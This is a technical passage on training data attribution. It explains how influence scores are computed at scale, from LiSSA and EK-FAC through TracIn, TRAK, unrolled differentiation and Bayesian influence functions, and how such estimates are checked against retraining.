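Estimating the effect of a training example requires an inverse Hessian, which nobody can compute for a large network. With a billion parameters, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries, which would fill four million terabytes at four bytes each. According to Koh and Liang, inverting a $p \times p$ matrix takes about $p^3$ operations. For this Hessian, that is $10^{27}$ operations, or about 30 years on a computer that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second.

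Even after computing the inverse, the analyst still has to compare each query with every training example. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) worked with English C4, a collection of 365 million passages of web text. For a billion-parameter model, one passage's gradient takes four gigabytes, so storing the gradients for all the passages would take about 1.5 million terabytes. Recomputing them for each query would take about as much computation as a full pass of training.

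The methods below differ mainly in which obstacle they reduce and what they give up to do so.

### Solving for one query at a time

The influence formula, $-\nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, gives the same result whichever multiplication comes first. Starting from the query takes a single product with the inverse Hessian,

$$s_q = H^{-1}\,\nabla L(q)$$

followed by a dot product with each training gradient. Starting from the training examples would take one inverse product for each of them.

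The vector $s_q$ solves the equation $Hs = \nabla L(q)$. A program can solve this equation without forming $H$, as long as it can multiply $H$ by a vector $v$. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along $v$, and it takes about as long to compute as an ordinary gradient.

**Conjugate gradients**, the standard solver, solves the equation by minimizing $\tfrac12 s^\top Hs - s^\top\nabla L(q)$. Reaching the exact answer can take as many iterations as there are parameters, but far fewer usually give a good approximation. Each iteration goes through the whole training set, so the method suits small datasets.

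Koh and Liang found a stochastic method faster. It goes by the name **LiSSA** and needs only a small batch of examples, or even a single one, at each step. In the damped version that Zhu and Cangelosi describe, it starts from $r_0 = \nabla L(q)$ and repeats

$$r_j = \nabla L(q) + \left(I - \alpha(\tilde G_j + \lambda I)\right) r_{j-1}$$

where $\tilde G_j$ is the curvature on the current batch, $\lambda$ is the damping and $\alpha$ is a step size. The estimate of $s_q$ is $\alpha r_j$. Take the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 again, with the number 2 as the query. The curvature is 1 and the query's gradient is 2, so $s_q = 2$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and no damping, successive estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875.

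For the digit classifier, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps, with one image per step. These 50,000 Hessian-vector products gave accurate estimates without using all 55,000 training images. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

LiSSA is slow when the curvature varies widely between directions. Each step multiplies the error in a direction of curvature $\mu$ by $1-\alpha(\mu+\lambda)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the damping. The step size must stay below about $1/(\mu_{\max}+\lambda)$ for the steepest direction to converge. If the steepest curvature is 100 and the damping is 0.01, removing 63% of the error in a flat direction takes about 10,000 steps. Large networks have many flat directions, and the calculation must be repeated for each query.

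### Setting the damping

With damping of 1 instead of 0.01, the same flat direction needs only about 100 steps. This speed has a price, because damping changes the answer as well as the time it takes to reach it. The inverse Hessian multiplies the part of a gradient that lies in a direction of curvature $\mu$ by $1/\mu$, and damping replaces this factor with $1/(\mu+\lambda)$:

| Curvature $\mu$ | Factor without damping | Factor with $\lambda = 0.1$ |
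|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.9 |

Damping barely affects the steep directions but stops the flat ones from dominating the score. If $\lambda$ is much larger than all the curvatures, every direction gets nearly the same factor, and the ranking becomes that of a plain dot product between gradients.

A fixed damping value such as 0.1 therefore means little by itself. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of the curvature matrix's mean eigenvalue, so it scales with the loss. An analyst should also repeat the calculation with damping several times larger and smaller. If the most influential examples change completely, the ranking depends more on the damping than on the data.

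### Factored curvature

**K-FAC**, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces the large curvature matrix with small ones that a computer can invert directly. Consider a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, and therefore $MP$ weights. For one example, let $a$ be the layer's input and $b$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The gradient for the weight that connects input $j$ to output $i$ is $b_i a_j$, so the curvature entry for two weights is the average of four numbers multiplied together. K-FAC splits this average in two:

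$$\mathbb E[b_i b_k\, a_j a_l] \approx \mathbb E[b_i b_k]\;\mathbb E[a_j a_l]$$

This is exact if the layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. The first factor comes from a $P\times P$ matrix $B$ and the second from an $M\times M$ matrix $A$. If $V$ is the query's gradient for this layer, arranged as a $P\times M$ matrix, the inverse product is simply

$$B^{-1}\,V A^{-1}$$

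For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have two million. K-FAC also sets all curvature between different layers to zero.

The gradients used to estimate $B$ should be computed with labels drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities. Using the training labels instead is an easy mistake, and it gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which approximates the curvature less well.

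**EK-FAC** adds a correction. It keeps the eigenvectors of $A$ and $B$, which form the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, but measures the curvature along each pair of eigenvectors afresh instead of multiplying two eigenvalues. The calculation for a query has three steps:

1. Rotate the gradient into the new coordinates, $V' = Q_B^\top V Q_A$.
2. Divide each entry $V'_{ij}$ by $\Lambda_{ij}+\lambda$, where $\Lambda_{ij}$ is the average squared gradient measured in that direction.
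3. Rotate the result back by multiplying by $Q_B$ on the left and $Q_A^\top$ on the right.

Grosse and colleagues' final formula for this calculation transposes the wrong matrices when eigenvectors are stored in columns, so an implementation should use the order above. Changing the damping value requires only a new division here, whereas LiSSA must solve the whole equation again.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest earlier application they cite was to image models with 300 million. They found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster. In a language model, each layer's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in a passage, so its entries are no longer simple products $b_i a_j$. They estimated $A$ and $B$ as if the tokens were independent, then measured $\Lambda$ with the complete summed gradients,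 so that at least the curvature along each chosen direction was right.

Storage is the main burden. The eigenvectors and $\Lambda$ take $M/P + P/M + 1$ times as much memory as the layer's weights. This factor is 3 for a square layer and 5.25 when one side is four times as wide as the other. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by splitting the curvature within each layer into blocks. For simplicity, they scored only the feed-forward layers, not attention.

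Since EK-FAC ignores curvature between layers, each influence score is the sum of separate contributions from each layer. The analyst can divide the score further among the tokens of a training passage. This shows roughly which phrase mattered, but each token's gradient also depends on the surrounding text, so a token's contribution is not the effect of deleting it.

The extra eigenvalue correction may not always be worth another pass over the data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found no clear improvement from it and used plain K-FAC. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC's error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models, but their proof assumes that the true curvature has the same eigenvectors as the approximation. This assumption leaves out the error from splitting the average and from separating the layers, which more data cannot remove. LiSSA's error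 does shrink with more steps and larger batches. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver, but this requires hundreds of extra steps per query.

### Sharing the training gradients

EK-FAC makes the inverse product quick to compute but doesn't remove the second obstacle, which is computing the gradients of all the training examples. Grosse and colleagues first tried a keyword search, which picked the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This saves a great deal of computation but can miss the most interesting cases, where a model has learned from passages that express a similar idea in different words.

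They instead handled many queries together. The program computes each training gradient once, compares it with all the stored query vectors and discards it. To fit hundreds of queries in memory, they compressed each layer's query vector to a rank-32 matrix, which barely changed the scores. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, this reduces 100 million numbers to 640,000.

An analyst with only one query can avoid most of the training gradients by turning the calculation round. The influence formula treats $q$ and $z$ alike, so a small training step on the query should change the loss on $z$ by about as much as the reverse. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, take ten steps that make the query more likely and ten from the same starting point that make it less likely. They then compare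 each training example's loss under the two altered models:

$$L(z,\theta^*+\delta) - L(z,\theta^*-\delta) \approx 2\,\nabla L(z)^\top\delta, \qquad \delta \propto F^{-1}\nabla L(q)$$

Here $\theta^*$ denotes the original weights and $F$ is a Fisher matrix with only its diagonal kept. After one pass to estimate $F$, scoring takes two forward passes per training example. Berdoz and colleagues rank examples by the absolute difference, which mixes helpful examples with harmful ones. Keeping the sign would separate the two without extra computation.

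### TracIn: gradient products at checkpoints

The simplest way to avoid inverting the curvature is to leave it out. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts instead from how much the loss on the query fell during the training steps that used $z$. If each step used a single example, adding up these falls over all the training examples would give exactly the total fall in the query's loss.

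A gradient step on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z)$, which lowers the query's loss by about $\eta\,\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(q)$. Recording this at every step would require knowing the queries before training, so the practical version of **TracIn** uses $k$ saved copies of the weights, or checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_{t_i})$$

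A positive score means that $z$ is helpful, which is the opposite of the sign convention for $\mathcal I$. The formula assumes that the model trains on each example once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the formula gives two identical training examples the same score, whereas the step-by-step version usually doesn't, because the model trains on them at different times.

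Pruthi and colleagues recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly, because late in training the loss hardly changes and the gradients are small. In their MNIST experiment, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that analysts often use only the last checkpoint to save computation. The score is then a plain gradient product, and unusual examples with very large gradients can dominate it. Dividing each gradient by its length, which turns the product into a cosine, removes this effect but also removes any real difference in how strongly examples affected the model.

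TracIn needs one gradient per example at each checkpoint and works with any architecture. It is a sensible method to try first if checkpoints exist, but it measures an example's effect during training, which can differ from the effect of deleting that example. If a training set contains two copies of an example, deleting one may change almost nothing, but TracIn assigns influence to both.

### Compressed gradients

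A program that stores the training gradients can reuse them for every later query, but first it has to make them much smaller. A random projection multiplies each gradient $g$ by a fixed random matrix $P$, which reduces it from $p$ numbers to $k$. Dot products between the projected gradients approximate those between the original gradients.

**TRAK** combines this with a curvature correction. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, approximate the network's output as a linear function of its weights near the trained values. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients of its output, so the single-example Newton step applies. After projection, the formula that *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives for the scores of all the training examples is

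$$\tau(q) = \phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q$$

where $\phi_q = P^\top g_q$ is the query's short vector, the rows of $\Phi$ are those of the $n$ training examples, and the diagonal matrix $Q$ holds $1-p_i$, the model's shortfall from certainty on each example's correct label. The matrix to invert is only $k\times k$. The full Newton step also divides by one minus the leverage, but Park and colleagues found that they could drop this correction without making the predictions worse.

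TRAK averages its scores over several models trained on random subsets of the data, because one network's scores partly reflect its random starting weights. It is 100 to 1,000 times faster than comparably accurate methods that train thousands of models, but most analysts of a large language model cannot carry out even a few extra training runs.

If $k$ is too small, scores between unrelated examples can hide the real signal. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that for a model with $d$ parameters, projection shrinks an example's score on itself by a factor of order $k/d$, but shrinks the bound on scores between unrelated examples only by $\sqrt{k/d}$. Keeping one dimension in 100 therefore makes the self-score about 100 times smaller, but the bound only about ten times smaller. For a reliable ranking, $k$ has to be much larger than $d/\|\beta^*\|^2$, where $\beta^*$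 is the vector of true parameters in the paper's statistical model.

Chang and colleagues' method, **TrackStar**, applies compressed gradients to a full pretraining corpus. It scales the gradients by the optimizer's record of their past sizes, projects them, corrects for curvature and normalises their length. They built an index of C4 for a model with eight billion parameters and compared each query with every passage, without a keyword search. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the index's storage at up to 87 terabytes, or about 240 kilobytes per passage. Adding a query takes little more than reading through the index.

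Other methods save computation or storage by using the structure of each layer's gradient, which is a product of inputs and output gradients. LoGra projects the two parts separately, so it never forms the full gradient. *LoRIF* (2026) goes further by storing each projected gradient as a product of two thin matrices. For example, a $64\times64$ projected gradient has 4,096 numbers, but a rank-4 version needs 512. *LoRIF* also keeps only the main directions of the curvature matrix, because the full matrix would not fit in memory at large projection sizes. In tests it needed eight to nine times less storage than LoGra for about the same accuracy, and it ran on models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

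### Following the training run

All the methods that invert a Hessian describe the trained model as if it had settled at a minimum, and TracIn ignores what happens after each step. **Unrolled differentiation** avoids both problems by following a change in one training step through all the later ones. Suppose the model trains on $z$ by itself at step $t$ of a run that ends with weights $\theta_T$. Skipping that update changes the query's loss by about

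$$\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top\left[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_s H_s)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

where $H_s$ is the Hessian on the batch at step $s$. Each factor in the product shows how much of the original change survives one more step.

The result can have the opposite sign to TracIn's. For example, suppose an estimate of the mean starts at 0 and is updated with one step each on 1, 2, 3 and 10, with a learning rate of 0.5. It moves to 0.5, 1.25, 2.125 and finally 6.0625. The step on 1 brings the estimate closer to the query, 2, so TracIn gives it a score of $+1$, which means helpful. But each later step halves the initial shift of 0.5, leaving 0.0625 at the end. By then the estimate has overshot the query, so the remaining shift is harmful. Skipping the first step would leave the estimate at 6 and lower the query's loss from 8.25 to 8.

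Unrolling also shows what the classical formula gets wrong about unfinished training. Suppose the curvature $\mu$ in some direction stays constant and the example contributes equally at each of $T$ steps. Adding up what survives gives

$$\eta\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}(1-\eta\mu)^j = \frac{1-(1-\eta\mu)^T}{\mu}$$

For a very long run, this factor approaches $1/\mu$, the factor in the inverse Hessian. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 10,000 steps, it is still 0.1 for a curvature of 10, but for a curvature of 0.001 it is 9.95 instead of 1,000, because training ends before the model has moved far in the flat direction. Stopping training early acts much like damping of $1/(\eta T)$, here 0.1.

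*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces **SOURCE**, which uses this kind of shortcut. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as steady within each one, so it needs one curvature estimate per segment instead of one per step. The method suits models trained in stages or with a learning rate that changes a lot.

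**MAGIC** (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. It starts from the query's gradient at the end of training and works backwards through every training step, recording how much each example's weight affected the result. One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on one query. In the example with four numbers, the query's slope is 4.06 at the end and halves with each step back. Multiplying the slope by the shift each number caused gives that number's influence.

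As *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains, the derivative is exact only if the training procedure is smooth and the random seed and data order stay fixed. It describes that particular run, not what an average new run would do without the example. The program also has to save or recompute the weights at every step. Only the derivative is exact, so predicting the effect of deleting an example still means extrapolating linearly.

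Repeating the backward pass for hundreds of queries is impractical. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) therefore uses sketching, a form of random compression, to estimate influences for many queries at once.

An approximate method should at least account for the optimizer that trained the model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that earlier formulas describe plain gradient descent, while most modern models use AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, so removing an example from one step also changes the size of later steps. The paper's correction tracks the change through these averages as well as the weights. For GPT-2 trained with a learning rate of 0.00005, it raised the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of skipping an update from 0.43 to 0.83.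 The number of steps in the calculation still grows only in proportion to the length of the training run.

### Sampling nearby weights

**Bayesian influence functions** avoid computing the inverse Hessian. The program repeatedly makes small random changes to the trained weights and each time records the losses on the training example and the query. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the model relies on the same weights for both.

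Kreer and colleagues draw the weights from a distribution centred on the trained values $\hat\theta$:

$$p_\gamma(\theta) \propto \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2\right)$$

The first term makes weights with a high training loss unlikely, and the second keeps the samples close to $\hat\theta$. Giving $z$ a little extra weight makes positions where its loss is high less likely still. The average loss on the query then falls if it is high at the same positions. The exact rate of change is

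$$\mathrm{BIF}(z,q) = -\mathrm{Cov}_\gamma\big(L(z,\theta),\,L(q,\theta)\big)$$

To see how this relates to the classical formula, let $\Delta = \theta-\hat\theta$ and approximate the total training loss by a quadratic with Hessian $nH$. The samples then follow a normal distribution with covariance $(nH+\gamma I)^{-1}$. To first order, the two losses change by $\nabla L(z)^\top\Delta$ and $\nabla L(q)^\top\Delta$, so

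$$\mathrm{BIF}(z,q) \approx -\nabla L(q)^\top(nH+\gamma I)^{-1}\nabla L(z) = -\frac1n\,\nabla L(q)^\top\left(H+\frac{\gamma}{n}I\right)^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

This is the classical influence divided by $n$, with damping of $\gamma/n$. In practice the sampler also multiplies the training loss by a constant $\beta$, which changes the covariance to $(\beta nH+\gamma I)^{-1}$. Lowering $\beta$ therefore increases the effective damping, as raising $\gamma$ does. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses this form of the covariance.

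For the four numbers with $\gamma=0$, the covariance gives the number 10 an influence of 2.97 on the query 2, compared with 3 from the classical formula. The difference comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the first-order calculation ignores. The Bayesian version includes higher-order terms in the derivative, but it shares the classical formula's error when it extrapolates to a whole deletion.

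The sampler works by adding random noise to ordinary training steps:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{2}\left[\frac{\beta n}{m}\sum_{k\in\text{batch}}\nabla L(z_k,\theta) + \gamma(\theta-\hat\theta)\right] + \text{noise of variance } \eta$$

where $m$ is the batch size. After each step, a forward pass over the training examples and queries records their losses. Anyone who implements the published algorithm should check how it stores them. It puts draw $t$ of chain $c$ in column $(c-1)C+t$, where $C$ is the number of chains, so chains usually overwrite each other's results. The multiplier should be the number of draws per chain.

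This approach works with any differentiable layer, while EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional ones. It also gives the influence of every training token on every query token from the same forward passes. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, for example, the losses on "She" and its French translation "elle" rose and fell together.

The amount of computation depends heavily on the number of training examples. Kreer and colleagues compared 400 training sequences with 18 queries using 2,000 draws, which takes about 836,000 single-sequence forward passes. For the largest models they tested, this was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, but the work of fitting EK-FAC's matrices was spread over only a few sequences. On an image model with two million parameters, EK-FAC was about five times faster. Scoring all of C4 with 2,000 draws would require running the model over the whole corpus 2,000 times.

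Sampling noise also limits how small an influence the method can detect. Even with 2,000 independent draws, the correlation between two unrelated losses would typically have a magnitude of about 0.02, and successive draws from one chain are not independent. The settings are also hard to choose, particularly for language models. Kreer and colleagues found the method less accurate than EK-FAC in a small test on fine-tuning a language model.

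### Learned shortcuts

Another approach is to train a small model to predict the scores of a slower method. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) first compute gradients for a sample of training examples and queries, using only the weights of LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained instead of the full model. They take the cosine between each pair of gradients, then train a text encoder so that the cosine between two texts' embeddings matches the cosine between their gradients. Scoring a new example then takes one pass through the encoder, which has only 68 million parameters in its smallest version, and the example is stored as 512 numbers.

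With a four-billion-parameter target model, Influcoder was 35 times faster than LoGra, excluding setup time. In a search for toxic examples among 10,000 texts, it took 126 seconds plus 247 for setup. LESS, an established method based on adapter gradients, took 4,801 seconds, and plain gradient similarity, the simplest alternative, took 1,373. Including setup, Influcoder was 13 times faster than LESS but less than four times faster than plain gradient similarity.

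The encoder has the same limits as the scores it learns from, which contain no curvature correction. It also does much worse on kinds of text it didn't see in training. It is best suited to repeated searches through large amounts of similar data. AirRep, a related method, learns from losses measured in thousands of small training runs, which takes more preparation but bases the scores on actual training.

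### Choosing a method

| Situation | Method | Main cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, few queries | Conjugate gradients or LiSSA | Up to thousands of Hessian-vector products per query | Little, if the solver converges |
| Large model, up to hundreds of queries, part of the corpus | EK-FAC with shared training gradients | Two passes to fit the curvature, one gradient per candidate example, and memory of three or more times the layer's weights | Curvature between layers |
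| Saved checkpoints, quick first look | TracIn | One gradient per example per checkpoint | Curvature and later training |
| Model small enough to train several times | TRAK | A few training runs and one gradient per example for each | Detail lost in projection |
| Many queries over a whole corpus | TrackStar, LoGra or LoRIF | One gradient per example, then up to tens of terabytes of storage | Detail lost in compression |
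| One query, no stored gradients | Training steps on the query itself | Two forward passes per example | Most of the curvature |
| Training in stages or far from convergence | SOURCE | Checkpoints and a curvature estimate for each segment | Changes within a segment |
| Few queries about one reproducible run | MAGIC | One backward pass through all of training per query | Variation between runs |
| A few hundred examples, or influence between tokens | Bayesian influence functions | One forward pass per example per draw, often thousands of draws | Influences smaller than the sampling noise |
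| Repeated searches of similar data | Influcoder | Gradients for a sample, then one pass through a small encoder per example | Curvature, and accuracy on unfamiliar data |

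## Checking whether an influence estimate is right

An influence estimate predicts the result of a training run that nobody has done, so the direct check is to do some of those runs. This soon takes a lot of compute, and tests that need less compute give weaker evidence. The analyst also has to decide which kind of retraining the estimate should predict. Much of the disagreement about whether influence functions work in deep networks comes from comparing the same estimates with the results of different kinds of retraining.

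### Four tests

Leave-one-out retraining is the strictest test. The analyst retrains the model a few dozen times, each time leaving out a different training example, and records the change in the query's loss. The analyst then usually reports the correlation between the estimated and measured changes. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of changes follow a straight line, and Spearman's rank correlation compares only their order.

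Neither correlation detects an error of scale. In the earlier example of the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, with 2 as the query, deleting each number in turn changes the query's loss by 2.5, 1.56, 0.72 and −2, while the influence estimates are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and −3. The first three estimates are 30% to 40% too small, and the fourth is impossible because it would make the loss negative. Yet Pearson's correlation is 0.98 and the rank correlation is 1. A plot of estimated against measured changes would show the problem.

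Random variation between training runs causes the opposite trouble, a low correlation for a good estimate. A network's final weights depend on its random starting weights and the order of the data. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of $s$ across examples, the noise in one retraining has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the analyst averages $r$ retrainings per example. Even a perfect estimator then has an expected correlation of only about

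$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2/r}}$$

If the noise is three times as large as the effects, this ceiling is 0.32 with one retraining per example, and raising it to 0.90 takes about 40 retrainings per example. In a large dataset, one example has a tiny effect, so the noise can easily be much more than three times as large.

Removing more data at once gives a larger effect to measure. The **linear datamodeling score**, which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK, uses random subsets of the training set, often half of it. The analyst trains a model on each subset $S_j$ and predicts its output on the query by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. The result is the rank correlation between predictions and real outputs:

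$$\mathrm{LDS}(q) = \mathrm{rankcorr}_j\Big(\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(q),\; f(q,\theta_{S_j})\Big)$$

Here $\tau_i(q)$ is the estimated contribution of example $i$ to the output $f$. The test may require training dozens or hundreds of models, but the same models can be reused for every query and attribution method.

The four numbers have six subsets of two, and the score for the loss on 2 is 0.90. It is below 1 because means of 1.5 and 2.5 are equally far from the query, but the added scores always rank a lower mean as better. The test is also a poor check on the effect of deleting a whole group of near-duplicates. If the training set has ten near-copies of an example, a random half excludes all of them only about once in a thousand times. Noise between runs lowers this score too, unless the analyst trains several models on each subset.

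A test that needs less compute, only a few training runs, is to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain, and compare the drop in performance with the drop from removing equally many random examples. This also resembles how many analysts want to use the scores. However, it checks only the top of the ranking, and only as a group. A correct ranking can fail if similar examples remain in the data and have the same effect on the model. The test can also pass a poor ranking that merely favours long or unusual texts whose removal would hurt any model, so the random examples should match the removed ones in such respects.

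The last test uses a corpus in which the responsible examples are known because researchers have planted or labelled them. The usual measure is precision at $k$, the share of the $k$ top-ranked examples that are among the known ones. Once the model is trained, comparing another method requires no further training. The test's weakness is that it assumes only the labelled examples are responsible. Precision is also hard to interpret without a simple baseline such as keyword search, which may find the same examples without access to the model.

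### The dispute over deep networks

Koh and Liang's evidence that influence functions could predict the results of retraining a neural network came from one network with 2,616 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether this held more widely and concluded that it mostly did not.

The first experiment used a tiny network trained on Iris, a classic dataset of flower measurements, because its Hessian could be computed exactly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too. Using the exact Hessian instead of LiSSA made only a marginal difference, so a poor solver was not the main cause of the low correlations.

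The next experiments used image classifiers. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay. The queries were the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
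| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The general decline from small networks to large ones is convincing, but the differences between neighbouring rows are not, because each number describes one query and the 40 training images with the highest scores. With 40 points, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.16 in either direction. The benefit of weight decay did not extend to some of the larger networks. On CIFAR-10, training without it raised the highest-loss correlation from 0.42 to 0.69 for ResNet18 and from 0.63 to 0.73 for VGG13.

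Testing only the top-ranked images may make the method look more accurate than it is. When Basu and colleagues tested images around the 30th percentile of influence for the small CNN, the correlation fell sharply.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, both correlations for two random queries were below 0.15. The reference itself was in doubt, because training the original model for two more passes, with no image removed, changed the loss on one of the two queries by 0.68. One could not expect to see the effect of a single image against a drift that large. The paper suggests removing groups of images instead.

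Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, examined the procedures used to validate influence estimates, starting with models that meet the convexity assumption. According to Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, Epifano and colleagues attributed part of the apparent fragility to the design of the evaluations and found that regularisation alone was not enough to remove it.

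A more influential reply came from *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, which split the gap between estimates and retraining into five parts. Three of them are differences in the question:

- **Warm-start gap.** Retraining from the original starting weights can lead to a different minimum from the one reached by continuing from the trained weights. Influence functions describe only the neighbourhood of the trained weights.
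- **Proximity gap.** Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from those weights, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
- **Non-convergence gap.** If the original run stopped early, further training also improves the fit to all the other examples, which has nothing to do with the deleted one.

The other two parts are actual errors. One comes from extrapolating along a straight line, and the other from solving inexactly for the inverse-Hessian product. In most of the networks tested, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the three gaps.

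Removing the gaps leaves the proximal Bregman response, which is how the trained model would change if it no longer had to fit $z$ but had to keep its weights and its outputs on the training data as close as possible to what they are now. Deleting $z$ corresponds to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ in the objective for this response. For classifiers, the Bregman term amounts to training the model on its own predicted probabilities instead of the labels. An analyst can therefore compute the response by ordinary training from the current weights and check the influence estimate against it.

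The team compared influence estimates with three references for networks trained on MNIST. The table shows rank correlations.

| Network | Retrained from the original starting weights | Retrained from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
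| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The individual numbers are rough because each model was retrained only 20 times, leaving out a different randomly chosen example each time. Random examples also have smaller effects than the top-ranked ones that Basu and colleagues used, and smaller effects are harder to measure. The difference between the last column and the others is still far too large to be chance.

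The two sides agree that influence estimates for deep networks predict the results of leave-one-out retraining badly. The results in the reply's first column are even worse than those it was written to explain. The two sides disagree only about whether this makes the estimates wrong or means that they estimate something else.

Agreement with the proximal Bregman response mainly tests the calculation. In the same experiments, raising the damping improved this agreement because it kept the weights near their current values, which shrank the extrapolation and solver errors, but it also widened the gap to real retraining.

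### Influence on a distribution of models

Averaging over many training runs reduces the noise, but it can also hide an effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset. The influence of an example is then the difference between the distributions with and without it. This difference can be measured by the change in the output's mean or variance, or by the Wasserstein distance. For a single output, the Wasserstein distance is calculated by taking two equally large sets of runs, sorting the results within each set, pairing them in order and taking the root mean square difference.

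Suppose a model gives a query a probability of 0.5 in every run, but after one training example is removed, it gives 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half. The mean doesn't change, so the usual average effect is zero, but the variance rises by 0.25 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.5. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression task. Removing one data point shifted the mean prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more across retrained models. A ranking by mean effect put a different point first.

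To predict such changes without retraining on the reduced data, they train several models on the full data and use unrolled differentiation to shift each one's weights. On a concrete-strength dataset, the predicted distribution was closer to the real one than the original distribution was. This is a modest standard, since the prediction only has to beat an assumption of no change.

The paper also proves, under certain assumptions, that influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training is long enough, even if the loss is not convex. This gives the scores some connection to retraining, but the connection is to many possible runs, so comparing the scores with one retrained network is a poor test of it.

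### Better calculations and different questions

Hong and colleagues found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. If influence functions estimate an unusual quantity, a more accurate Hessian might not have made them more useful. The experiments used 1,797 handwritten digits of 8 × 8 pixels and networks small enough to compare successive approximations, with varying depth, width and length of training. Most of the loss in accuracy came from K-FAC's eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects.

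This does not contradict Sindlinger and colleagues, who saw no clear benefit in language models. They applied K-FAC to compressed gradients, and the compression may lose more than the correction restores. An analyst who has already fitted K-FAC can test whether the correction helps by running both versions on a sample.

For methods that follow the training run, Deng and colleagues use a reference with almost no random variation. They skip one example in one update, then replay the rest of the run with the same batches. After they corrected the formula for the AdamW optimizer, its accuracy still depended heavily on the learning rate:

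| Model | Learning rate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.21 |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.79 |
| CNN, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| CNN, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.79 |
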